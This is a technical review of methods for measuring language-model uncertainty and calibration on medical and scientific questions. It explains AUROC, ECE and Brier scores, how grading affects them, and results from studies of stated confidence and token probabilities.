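# How well uncertainty methods for language models work on medical, scientific and legal questions

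## How uncertainty scores work and how studies grade them

A language model's wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones. An uncertainty score is a number that should show how likely an answer is to be wrong, while a confidence score should show how likely it is to be right. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) lists 35 methods for computing uncertainty scores. In medicine, science and law, the main use for these scores is to decide which answers a human expert must check, since nobody has time to check them all.

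A sample question from MedQA, a collection of medical board questions, shows why uncertainty scores are needed (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020, *What Disease does this Patient Have?*). A 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days. He recently had unprotected sex while travelling. His urine contains white blood cells, but a urine culture is negative, and he has no sores or rash. The options are *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, tuberculosis and *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis. Suppose a model gave this invented reply: "The most likely cause is *Treponema pallidum*. The patient had recent unprotected sex, and syphilis can be present before any sore appears." Both supporting statements are true, but the conclusion is wrong. The correct answer is chlamydia, which often causes white cells in the urine without other visible signs. A useful score would give this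 reply much lower confidence than the model's correct ones, perhaps 30%, so that a physician with time to check only a few answers would check this one first.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get an uncertainty score is to ask the model how confident it is, which is called verbalized confidence. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) show a model the question with its proposed answer and ask for a whole number from 0 to 100, then one short sentence of justification. Researchers can use this method with any chatbot. The scores tend to cluster near the top of the scale. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that they usually fall between 80 and 100, often in steps of five.

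A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it gives every possible next token a probability. For four-option questions, *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) rescales the probabilities of the letters A to D to add up to one and uses the chosen letter's share as the confidence. The probability of a free-text answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers are usually less probable, whatever they contain. Some commercial providers do not release token probabilities.

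Some methods estimate uncertainty from text alone, by measuring how much a model's answers agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly. The answers can differ because models usually choose tokens partly at random. Sample consistency is the share of runs that agree. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings, counting "chlamydia" and "a chlamydial infection" as one. Both methods need about ten runs per question, and both can miss an error that the model repeats. When Wang and colleagues drew eight answers to each MedQA question from an 8-billion-parameter model, all eight agreed on 746 questions, and on 100 of those all eight were wrong.

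A fourth group of methods checks the content of the model's answers. Some involve asking the model follow-up questions or comparing its claims with reference texts. Others measure the activity of the model's intermediate layers while it writes, which requires running the model on one's own machines. Conformal prediction can use scores from any of these methods to produce a set of answers designed to contain the right one at a chosen rate.

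### Discrimination and calibration

Uncertainty scores can be judged on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right. A hospital that wants to send the least certain tenth of answers to a physician needs discrimination, while a physician who acts on a displayed confidence of 80% also needs calibration.

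The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, write it as a probability: draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and ask how often the right one has the lower uncertainty. In terms of confidence, with ties counting half,

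AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ · P(c_right = c_wrong)

where c is the confidence. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Only the order of the scores enters, so halving every confidence changes nothing.

For calibration most studies report the expected calibration error, or ECE. The usual recipe, which Tahermazandarani and colleagues follow, cuts the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins and compares average confidence with accuracy inside each:

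ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, n is the total number of answers, and acc_m and conf_m are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. The best possible ECE is zero. Overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can cancel out. A bin with few answers also has a noisy accuracy, so the ECE of a small test may be unreliable.

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence c_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

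Brier = (1/n) · Σ (c_i − y_i)²

A lower score is better. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and it also depends on how many answers were right.

Take ten invented answers, seven right and three wrong:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 15 points |
| 70% | 4 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 5 points |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 points |

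Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in nine pairs, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in five, and the two tie in seven. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (9 + 3.5) / 21, or about 0.60. The ECE weights the gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level by that level's share of the answers, which gives 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08. The Brier score averages the squared errors. A right answer adds 0.01 at 90% confidence, 0.09 at 70% and 0.25 at 50%, while a wrong answer adds 0.81, 0.49 and 0.25. The average over the ten answers is 0.21.

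If all ten answers instead get a confidence of 70%, the ECE drops to 0, because 70% of them are right. The AUROC drops to 0.5, because every pair is a tie. The Brier score stays at exactly 0.21, because the gain in calibration equals the loss in separation. This uniform confidence has the better ECE, although it doesn't help a reviewer decide which answers to check first.

A low ECE alone does not show that a score can pick out errors, even when the model is more accurate. For example, a model might always state 90% and be right on 90 of 100 questions. All the answers fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE is 0. The AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same score. The Brier score is 0.09, better than the 0.21 in the ten-answer example, but only because this model makes fewer mistakes. A reviewer who can check 20 of the answers can do no better with these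 scores than by picking at random, which finds two of the ten errors on average.

*Performance of the Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4o, tested on 237 questions from a Chinese nurse licensing exam, gave high confidence to 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones. The difference is statistically significant (P = .03), but treating confidence as a high-or-low score gives an AUROC of about 0.53. The exact confidence numbers may have separated right answers from wrong ones a little better.

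A model's uncertainty scores can also rank its answers well but be poorly calibrated. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) compared ten open models on clinical questions and found that the smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, had the highest AUROC with semantic entropy but was among the worst for calibration. Poor calibration is the easier fault to correct. With enough graded answers, a hospital can work out that answers scored 90% are right 65% of the time in its own cases, and relabel the scores without changing their order. Relabelling can't help when every answer has the same score, because the new scores still wouldn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

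### The test sets

MedQA, the source of the chlamydia question, draws on real and mock board exams from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions, of which 1,273 form the test set. Many describe a patient at length and then ask for a diagnosis, a treatment or the next examination. Each question has four options, because Jin and colleagues deleted one wrong option at random from the American and mainland Chinese questions. The best system they tried in 2020 got 36.7% of the English questions right. *MedXpertQA* (January 2025) lists OpenAI's o1 at 96%. A model at that level gets only about 51 questions in the test set wrong, so studies of uncertainty have few errors to detect, and each error carries about 2% of the weight in an AUROC.

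*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is a much larger set of 193,155 questions in 21 subjects, taken from Indian postgraduate medical entrance exams and practice tests. The questions average about 13 tokens, compared with 117 for American MedQA questions, and many test a single fact such as a drug's name. Good results on MedMCQA are therefore mostly evidence that an uncertainty score can detect missing knowledge, not that it can detect bad reasoning about a patient.

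*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence with each question. The questions are titles of research papers, and the model must answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" from the paper's abstract with the conclusion removed. Experts labelled 1,000 of these questions, half of them for testing. About 55% of the labels are "yes", so a system that always answers "yes" is right about 55% of the time. The correct label is "maybe" for the 11% of questions where the evidence is uncertain, and a good model should give that answer with high confidence.

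*DDXPlus* (2022) describes a dataset of roughly 1.3 million synthetic patients, instead of exam questions, covering 49 diseases. According to *CLIMB* (2026), which builds on the data, each record lists the patient's age, sex, first symptom, further symptoms and history, along with one target disease and a list of alternative diagnoses. It also reports that all the diseases present with cough, sore throat or breathing trouble. Researchers can hide parts of a record and test whether a model's confidence falls. However, the target disease comes from a medical knowledge base and commercial diagnostic software, so a "right" answer is one that matches the simulation.

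Studies of scientific questions usually use GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people with or working towards a PhD in the field scored 65%, while skilled people from outside it scored 34% after more than half an hour each with web access. The Diamond subset contains 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most of the outsiders got wrong. With so few questions, a small difference in AUROC between two methods can easily be due to chance.

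### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

Clinicians rarely have four options to choose from, so some studies make multiple-choice exam questions open-ended by deleting the options and rewording the question. For example, "Which of the following is the most likely cause?" becomes "What is the most likely cause?" A random guess no longer has a 25% chance of being right, and the model cannot narrow the answer down to four candidates. Questions such as "Which of the following statements is true?" cannot be converted this way.

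The question format also changes what a score measures. When a question has four options, it is easy to read off the model's probability for each one. In free text, the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length, and the probability splits among different wordings of the same diagnosis. Measuring agreement between free-text answers also requires a person or a program to decide whether they mean the same thing.

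Some studies combine the two formats. Testoni and Calixto showed the model the options and had it write a long answer that included the chosen letter in square brackets. They also shuffled the options so that a bias toward option A would not be mistaken for knowledge. Software compared the letter with the answer key, so the grade depended on that letter alone. The token-probability score, however, covered the whole explanation, and much of what lowered it may have had nothing to do with the choice.

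### Who decides that an answer is right

AUROC, ECE and Brier scores all require labels that mark each answer right or wrong. For multiple-choice questions, these labels come from the exam key, and grading is nearly free of error. In Testoni and Calixto's study, 5–6% of replies ignored the bracket format, so a small model had to identify the intended option. It was right in 92 of 100 checked cases, which leaves about half a percent of all grades in doubt.

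The questions and answer keys are less reliable than the process of checking answers against them. *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (2024) estimates that 5.3% of MedQA's American questions refer to a photograph that the dataset leaves out. GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer these questions, while several other models always guessed. For *Medmarks* (2026), a practising physician sampled questions from four medical datasets, including MedQA and MedMCQA, and found one whose four options were just "A", "B", "C" and "D". PubMedQA was labelled more carefully than most datasets. One annotator saw the paper's conclusion, the other did not, and the two discussed any disagreement. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues dropped items on which the annotators could not agree, and put the remaining label error as low as 1%.

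The answer key for one specialty in Testoni and Calixto's data may be faulty. Their ten models scored between 27% and 35% on speech-language pathology, barely above guessing, although the two best reasoning models scored above 80% in each of the other ten specialties. The speech-language pathology questions came from MedExQA. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) removed one MedExQA question in that specialty, about which cranial nerve controls chewing, because the marked answer was wrong. One wrong answer is weak evidence, and neither study checked the whole key. But a largely faulty key would produce this pattern of scores, and it would make models that are confident and correct look badly overconfident.

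Wrong labels distort an evaluation more as models improve. Suppose a model answers 960 of 1,000 questions correctly and the answer key is wrong for 2% of questions. About 19 correct answers are then counted as errors, along with the 40 real ones, so about a third of the errors the uncertainty score is supposed to detect are actually correct answers.

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for labels that flip at random with probability p:

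AUROC_noisy = AUROC · (1 − 2p) + p

With 10% of labels flipped, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74 and a true 0.60 as 0.58. Every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5, but the ranking stays the same, at least with enough questions. These figures assume about as many wrong answers as right ones. The loss is larger when errors are rare. With 90 right answers, 10 wrong ones and the same 10% of flips, half the answers labelled wrong are right, and a perfect method would have a measured AUROC of only about 0.74.

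Grading free-text answers requires judgement. The key to the opening question is "Chlamydia trachomatis", and a grader must decide whether "non-gonococcal urethritis" is also correct or merely close. Physicians can do this, ideally with two grading separately and a third settling disputes, but their time is expensive and they differ in strictness. For *Med-HEAL* (2026), three medical students graded answers about hospital discharge summaries. The one who had not yet begun clinical training was consistently stricter than the other two, which lowered the overall agreement. Strictness also affects measured calibration. If a grader marks one in ten correct answers wrong for the model that always states 90%, the model's measured accuracy falls to 81% and its ECE rises from 0 to 0.09.

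Automatic grading is the cheap alternative. Older methods count the words that an answer shares with the key, which can produce errors that favour particular uncertainty scores. Unlike random errors, these change which method ranks first. For example, a word-overlap measure may fail the correct reply "The most likely cause is an infection with *Chlamydia trachomatis*" because most of its words are absent from the key. The reply's length also lowers its probability, so a token-probability score marks it as doubtful. The score then appears to have caught an error, even though the answer was correct. Santilli and colleagues found this effect when they tested eight uncertainty methods under seven ways of grading. Answer length alone, used as an uncertainty score, did about as well as real methods under word-overlap grading but came last when another language model did the grading.

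Of the grading methods in that study, language models used as judges came closest to human grades. Four annotators graded each of 450 answers to general questions. Santilli and colleagues advise checking a judge against human graders before using it on a new kind of task. *Med-HEAL* made this check for clinical answers and chose GPT-4o as the main grader, with people verifying selected cases. A judge can still share a bias with the uncertainty score being tested, most obviously when the same model produces both the grade and the score.

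The choice of grader can also make a method look better than it is. Ielanskyi and colleagues took each uncertainty method in turn and picked the grading rule that favored it most. One simple score, the lowest token probability in the answer, then ranked in the top three in half of the comparisons, up from about one in eight. They recommend computing the AUROC separately under several judge models and prompts and averaging the results. The spread of the estimate is as much as 0.04 with one judge, and falls by about half with four. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers a statistical correction for a judge's bias. Such a correction can fix a total such as overall accuracy, but an AUROC depends on which individual answers the judge got wrong.

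## Asking the model to state its confidence

A researcher can ask for a confidence rating with the answer or in a separate message afterwards. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested a plain one-step prompt: "Read the question, provide your answer, and your confidence in this answer." In a two-step version, the second message repeats the question with the model's answer and asks only for a rating. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) addressed the model as an experienced physician and asked it to "rate the uncertainty of the proposed answer" from 0 to 100, where 100 meant "definitely certain". This wording is confusing because a high number means low uncertainty. A model that took "uncertainty" literally would score its surest answers near 0, but the calibration errors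 in the study are too small for this to have happened often.

Xiong and colleagues also tried putting the second step in a new chat session, on the theory that people find other people's mistakes more easily than their own. Other prompts ask for several numbers. A Top-K prompt asks for the model's K best guesses and a probability for each, and a prompt for a multiple-choice question can ask for probabilities for all the options that add up to 100%. With a multi-step prompt, the model rates its confidence in each step of its reasoning and the researcher multiplies the ratings, so an answer with five steps rated 95% each gets 77%.

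### Results up to 2023

Xiong and colleagues ran the plain prompt on five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and eight question sets, none of them medical. Most stated values fell in the usual range of 80 to 100, whether or not the answers were right. GPT-4 was much better calibrated than GPT-3 (average ECE of 0.18, down from 0.52) but only a little better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones (average AUROC of 0.63, up from 0.51).

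When GPT-4 reasoned step by step through a set of school maths problems, it got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was therefore only 0.064, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. In the study, better prompts often narrowed this gap by raising accuracy, while stated confidence hardly changed.

### Six models on medical exam questions

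Boie and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA and asked six commercial models all 2,000. The table shows averages across the specialties.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

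Expected calibration error (ECE) does not depend only on accuracy, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini were right equally often but GPT-5-mini's ECE was 1.5 times as large. Boie and colleagues caution that models may use the 0–100 scale differently, so the ranking may partly reflect how each model expresses confidence.

The study's main conclusion is that calibration varies by specialty. Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. These specialties also had the highest and lowest accuracy, respectively, as one would expect from models that state much the same confidence in every specialty. Boie and colleagues did not control for the difficulty or style of the questions. The estimates are also somewhat noisy, with 100 questions per specialty. Even a perfectly calibrated model that always stated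 90% confidence would have an average ECE of about 0.024 by chance, and more if its answers were spread over several bins.

Boie and colleagues distinguish "being right" from "knowing you are right" and treat a low ECE as evidence of the second. But they report no AUROC, and some of the models would have had a similar ECE if they had stated the same confidence for every answer. Gemini 2.5 would have scored 0.096 by always stating 100%, compared with its measured 0.094. GPT-5 would have scored about 0.05 by always stating 95%, which is better than its measured 0.063. The models' actual confidence scores may well have separated right answers from wrong ones better than a constant would, but ECE does not measure this. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) describes two open models for which a single fitted parameter removed most of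 the calibration error. Even then, setting aside the least confident answers helped substantially only with the most accurate model, and the paper recommends reporting discrimination as well.

Boie and colleagues also claim, incorrectly, that an ECE of 0.10 means "confidently wrong" recommendations in at least one in ten decisions. A model that states 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of 0.10, but it is underconfident. If a model is overconfident throughout, an ECE of 0.10 does imply that at least a tenth of its answers are wrong, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. Those wrong answers need not be confident, though, since a model that states 60% confidence and is right half the time has the same ECE.

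Underconfidence of this kind occurs. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of mouth disease, Claude Opus 4.7 had an ECE of 0.251 and Gemini Pro 3 had 0.083, but their Brier scores were almost equal, at 0.104 and 0.109. Claude could hardly have had such a low Brier score if it had been overconfident by 25 points, so most of its calibration error must have come from underconfidence.

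Directly counting confident errors avoids the problem. Tahermazandarani and colleagues did this on 500 MedMCQA questions, with a cut-off of 80% confidence. GPT-4o got 78% right with an average stated confidence of 91%, and 18% of all its answers were confident errors. GPT-5 was slightly underconfident, with 83% right and an average stated confidence of 81%, and only 3.4% of its answers were confident errors.

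### How far right and wrong answers differ

Two studies tested whether older models' stated confidence separates right medical answers from wrong ones. *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2025) tested 48 commercial and open models on 300 board-style questions. Six of the models were quantized, which means their numbers are stored less precisely so that they can run on smaller machines. The questions came from a self-assessment exam behind a paywall, so the models had probably not seen them in training. Each model rated its confidence in its answers from 0 to 10.

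Accuracy ranged from 30% to 82%, but average confidence ranged only from 8.0 to 9.6. In the six models that Naderi and colleagues examined more closely, confidence stayed level even as the questions became harder for human test takers and the models made more mistakes. The highest AUROC was 0.626, for OpenAI's o1-mini. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE (0.100), but its AUROC was 0.576, so a hospital that chose its model by ECE would have picked one that was barely better than chance at flagging its own errors.

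Taken at face value, o1-preview's confidence ratings had a Brier score of 0.157, worse than the 0.150 it would have scored by stating 82%, its actual accuracy, for every answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would also have scored better with a constant. Finding the right constant, however, requires someone to grade a sample of answers.

Quantization had no consistent effect. The ECE of Llama 3 8B rose from 0.45 to 0.61 in the quantized version, as its accuracy fell from 43% to 30%, while the ECE of Gemma 2 9B stayed at 0.39. About 8% of answers came without a usable rating. Some models did not give one when asked, and others, especially those that reason at length, reached the limit on reply length before giving one. Ratings may therefore be missing more often for questions that took more reasoning.

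*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 655 licensing exam questions from five specialties. GPT-4 reworded each question twice, bringing the total to 1,965, and two physicians checked a fifth of the rewordings for changes in meaning. Each model picked an answer and divided 100% among the four options to show its confidence in each. The weaker models tended to state higher confidence. GPT-3.5 got 49% of the questions right and stated 82% confidence on average, while GPT-4o got 74% right and stated 63%. Across models and specialties, the correlation between accuracy and confidence in correct answers was −0.40.

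The twelve models' average confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. The widest gap in the paper's table is 5.9 points, for Llama-3-70B, although the text gives GPT-4o's 5.4 points as the largest. Qwen2-7B's confidence was about two points higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Several gaps are statistically significant, but they are small compared with the spread of the scores. GPT-4o's confidence had a standard deviation of about 15 points for both right and wrong answers, so the two sets of scores overlapped heavily.

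Comparing the two studies shows how much it matters how a model is asked for its confidence. GPT-4o got 74% right in both. It rated its confidence 8.9 out of 10 on the gastroenterology questions but stated 63% when it had to divide its confidence among options, so it was overconfident in the first study and underconfident in the second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also got 74% right in both, gave 8.6 out of 10 in the first and 70% in the second. The questions and prompts also differed in other ways, but the differences in confidence are large enough that it is risky to call a model overconfident without saying how it was asked.

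The separation between right and wrong answers hardly changed. GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.604 on gastroenterology questions. Omar and colleagues report no AUROC, but their averages and standard deviations imply about 0.60 if the scores are roughly bell-shaped.

### Models released in 2026

Stated confidence has become more informative in at least one recent model, GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, mainly studied Jev, a model that returns probabilities without writing text, but for comparison they also asked GPT-6 Sol to write a probability for every option. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, asked it to do the same on RheumBench, a set of difficult cases. The figures below are for GPT-6 Sol with its default level of reasoning.

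| Test set | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA (exam questions, some unanswerable) | 1,373 | 82.7% | 0.146 | 0.80 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 500 | 78.2% | 0.141 | 0.73 |
| DiagnosisArena (published cases) | 915 | 82.4% | 0.084 | 0.77 |
| RheumBench (rare rheumatic diseases and look-alikes) | 52 | 76.9% | 0.074 | 0.87 |

All four AUROCs are well above 0.63, the best result in gastroenterology, but the test sets differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The format of the request probably doesn't explain the improvement, since Omar and colleagues also asked for a confidence figure for every option and the older models still did poorly. An AUROC of 0.77 is useful in practice. On DiagnosisArena, GPT-6 Sol stated a confidence below 90% for 29% of its answers, and those answers included about 64% of its errors, calculated from the reported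 percentages.

GPT-6 Sol was still overconfident on MetaMedQA. Its stated confidence averaged 97%, and was 90% or more on 180 of its 237 errors. However, 148 of the errors came from the 162 questions whose correct answer was "I don't know or cannot answer", 100 of them about an organ that does not exist. On the 1,096 questions with an ordinary correct option, it was right 94.6% of the time. Much of the high ECE therefore comes from the model failing to notice that a question has no answer, rather than misjudging its medical knowledge.

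The rheumatology study also included 172 Spanish specialty exam questions, but GPT-6 Sol missed only one, a question from 2011–2012 whose official answer may be out of date. The 52 RheumBench cases are more informative. All 23 answers with a stated probability of at least 90% were right. But only 12 answers were wrong, so the AUROC of 0.87 could be off by about 0.1 in either direction. Most of the cases were also published reports that the model may have seen in training.

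The improvement does not extend to small models. Madrid-García and colleagues ran Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B on local machines, and on the same cases their AUROCs were between 0.57 and 0.62 and their ECEs about 0.3. Some larger models also fail to show the improvement, at least with images. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave nearly the same confidence rating to every case. The correlation between their confidence and that of three dermatologists was 0.18 for Claude and 0.08 for Gemini. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, a study of heart tracings, Gemini's average stated confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong.

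A model's calibration on one kind of question is also a poor guide to its calibration on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in Boie and colleagues' study. But in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, it had an ECE of 0.28 on ultrasound cases, even after its ratings were averaged over 20 runs.

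Outside medicine, some 2026 models state clearly useful confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 newly written questions on spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books and facts that a model could not know. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, and its stated confidence scored better than stating that figure for every answer, which would have given 0.143. In gastroenterology, stated confidence did not beat a constant. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model of the same generation, had a Brier score of 0.367, which is worse than guessing at random and stating 25%. The questions were chosen to include many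 that a model should be unsure about, and models may be less cautious on exam questions.

### Why models overstate their confidence

A model whose stated confidence barely changes from one question to the next will look overconfident wherever its accuracy is low, which explains part of the overconfidence. The flat ratings in gastroenterology and the specialty results on MedMCQA fit this account. Naderi and colleagues suggest that newer models may be better calibrated mainly because they are right more often. This does not explain why the stated confidence is so high.

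Xiong and colleagues suggest that models express confidence in high, round numbers because they imitate people, who tend to do the same in the kind of text that models learn from. Tahermazandarani and colleagues suggest that training on tasks that nearly always have an answer may teach a model to give one whatever the evidence. Boie and colleagues suspect differences in how companies train their models to respond to users. All three ideas are plausible, but none of these studies tested them by changing the training and measuring the effect. Boie and colleagues say that they came up with their explanations after seeing the results.

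The effect of the prompt's wording is easier to test. Naderi and colleagues chose a prompt that improved accuracy partly by having the model act as an expert, and they suspect that this also raised its confidence. Boie and colleagues' prompt assigned a similar role. *A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities* (Jeon and Lee, 2025) compared three prompts on two versions of the open model Gemma, one with extra medical training. The models checked reports of clinical trials against CONSORT, a standard checklist of what such reports should contain. Both were overconfident, especially when the prompt told them to act as an expert auditor.

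That only weakly supports the role-play explanation, because the other two prompts also differed in asking for step-by-step reasoning or supplying worked examples. Jeon and Lee also strictly tested whether the model had picked the same sentences as the experts, which kept measured performance low under every prompt and made any stated confidence look excessive. Their design should have produced 3,432 results, but they report 1,986 and don't clearly explain why.

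A model may also overrate its answer because it has not considered alternatives, a problem the Top-K prompt addresses directly. Xiong and colleagues found that, with GPT-3.5, Top-K gave an average ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.25 and 0.56 for a step-by-step prompt. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested small models on medical images and found that Top-K was the only variation of the stated-confidence prompt that consistently improved calibration. Failing to consider alternatives is therefore probably part of the cause of overconfidence, at least in weaker models. With GPT-4, rating the answer in a separate session gave the most consistent gains.

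More reasoning does not reliably improve a model's stated confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues measured Brier scores for GPT-5 of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. On MetaMedQA, GPT-6 Sol's ECE was 0.146 with reasoning and 0.145 without. Its AUROC was higher with reasoning on DiagnosisArena (0.77 against 0.73) but lower on PubMedQA (0.73 against 0.79).

### What the method offers

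Stated confidence needs no access to a model's internals. Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not get token probabilities for GPT-5, and GPT-6 Sol returned them for only some of the options. Where Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho could compare stated probabilities with token probabilities, the stated ones did better. With reasoning turned off, GPT-6 Sol's stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.73 on DiagnosisArena, compared with 0.67 for its token probabilities, and 0.79 on PubMedQA, compared with 0.56.

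The method also takes little compute. A one-step prompt adds a few words to the reply and a two-step prompt adds one short request, while sample consistency requires several complete answers. A long explanation does not automatically lower the confidence rating.

Users need no training to understand a model's stated confidence. Boie and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less on a model's answers when it expresses uncertainty. This helps only if the model expresses more uncertainty about its wrong answers than about its correct ones.

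## Reading confidence from token probabilities

A researcher can read a model's confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in its answer, without asking for a rating or running the model again. Services that release these probabilities usually return their natural logarithms, called log probabilities or logprobs. A log probability of 0 means 100%, and −0.105 means 90%.

### One letter or a whole text

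For a multiple-choice question, some studies use the raw probability of the answer letter as the confidence score. Others, like Tahermazandarani and colleagues, rescale it so that the options add up to one:

confidence = p_chosen / (p_A + p_B + p_C + p_D)

Raw and rescaled confidence differ only when the model gives noticeable probability to tokens that are not option letters, such as the first word of an explanation. If B gets 60%, the other three letters get 20% between them and all other tokens get 20%, the raw confidence is 60% and the rescaled confidence is 75%.

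Shannon entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the options:

H = −Σ p_k · ln p_k

Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and highest when all the options are equally likely. If B has 60%, the entropy is lower when C has the other 40% than when A, C and D share it, because the probability is split between two options instead of four.

A free-text answer has many tokens, so a formula has to combine their probabilities. These are four common choices for an answer of L tokens with probabilities p_1 to p_L:

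| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean probability | (1/L) · Σ p_l |
| Minimum probability | min(p_1, …, p_L) |
| Sequence likelihood | p_1 · p_2 · … · p_L |
| Perplexity | exp(−(1/L) · Σ ln p_l) |

Sequence likelihood is the probability a model assigns to the exact wording of an answer. Some papers use G-NLL, the negative logarithm of this probability for the answer produced by always choosing the most probable next token. Perplexity adjusts sequence likelihood for length. It equals 1 when the model assigns every token a probability of 1, and rises as those probabilities fall.

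*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten token scores. The one called "Maximum Sequence Probability" is actually the highest probability of any single token in the answer. Most answers contain at least one token with a high probability, so this score is likely to be high whether the answer is right or wrong.

Each token's probability also depends on everything the model has already written. Suppose a model answers the chlamydia question by first arguing for syphilis and then giving a letter. The letter for *Treponema pallidum* will have a probability near 100%, mostly because it matches the argument. Any doubt about the diagnosis will appear earlier in the text, if at all.

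### Nine models on medical exams

Bentegeac and colleagues avoided that problem by asking for the letter first. For *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, they gave nine models 2,522 American licensing exam questions from MedQA in 2024. They asked each model for the letter of the correct answer and then for a confidence rating from 0 to 100, with no explanation. They used the raw probability of the letter and set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to 0.

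The table shows the AUROC of each kind of confidence, the best cut-off for the letter probability, and how often answers above and below that cut-off were right.

| Model | Stated confidence (AUROC) | Letter probability (AUROC) | Best cut-off | Right above | Right below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 100% | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 | 99% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 100% | 94% | 57% |
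| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 | 91% | 84% | 48% |
| Gemma 2-27b | 0.56 | 0.76 | 100% | 85% | 47% |
| Gemma 2-9b | 0.60 | 0.74 | 100% | 78% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1-8b | 0.56 | 0.73 | 91% | 78% | 45% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 92% | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 | 98% | 73% | 45% |

In all nine models, letter probability separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did. Models usually put nearly all the probability on one option when they were right, but often split it among several when they were wrong, even though they then stated a confidence of 80 or more.

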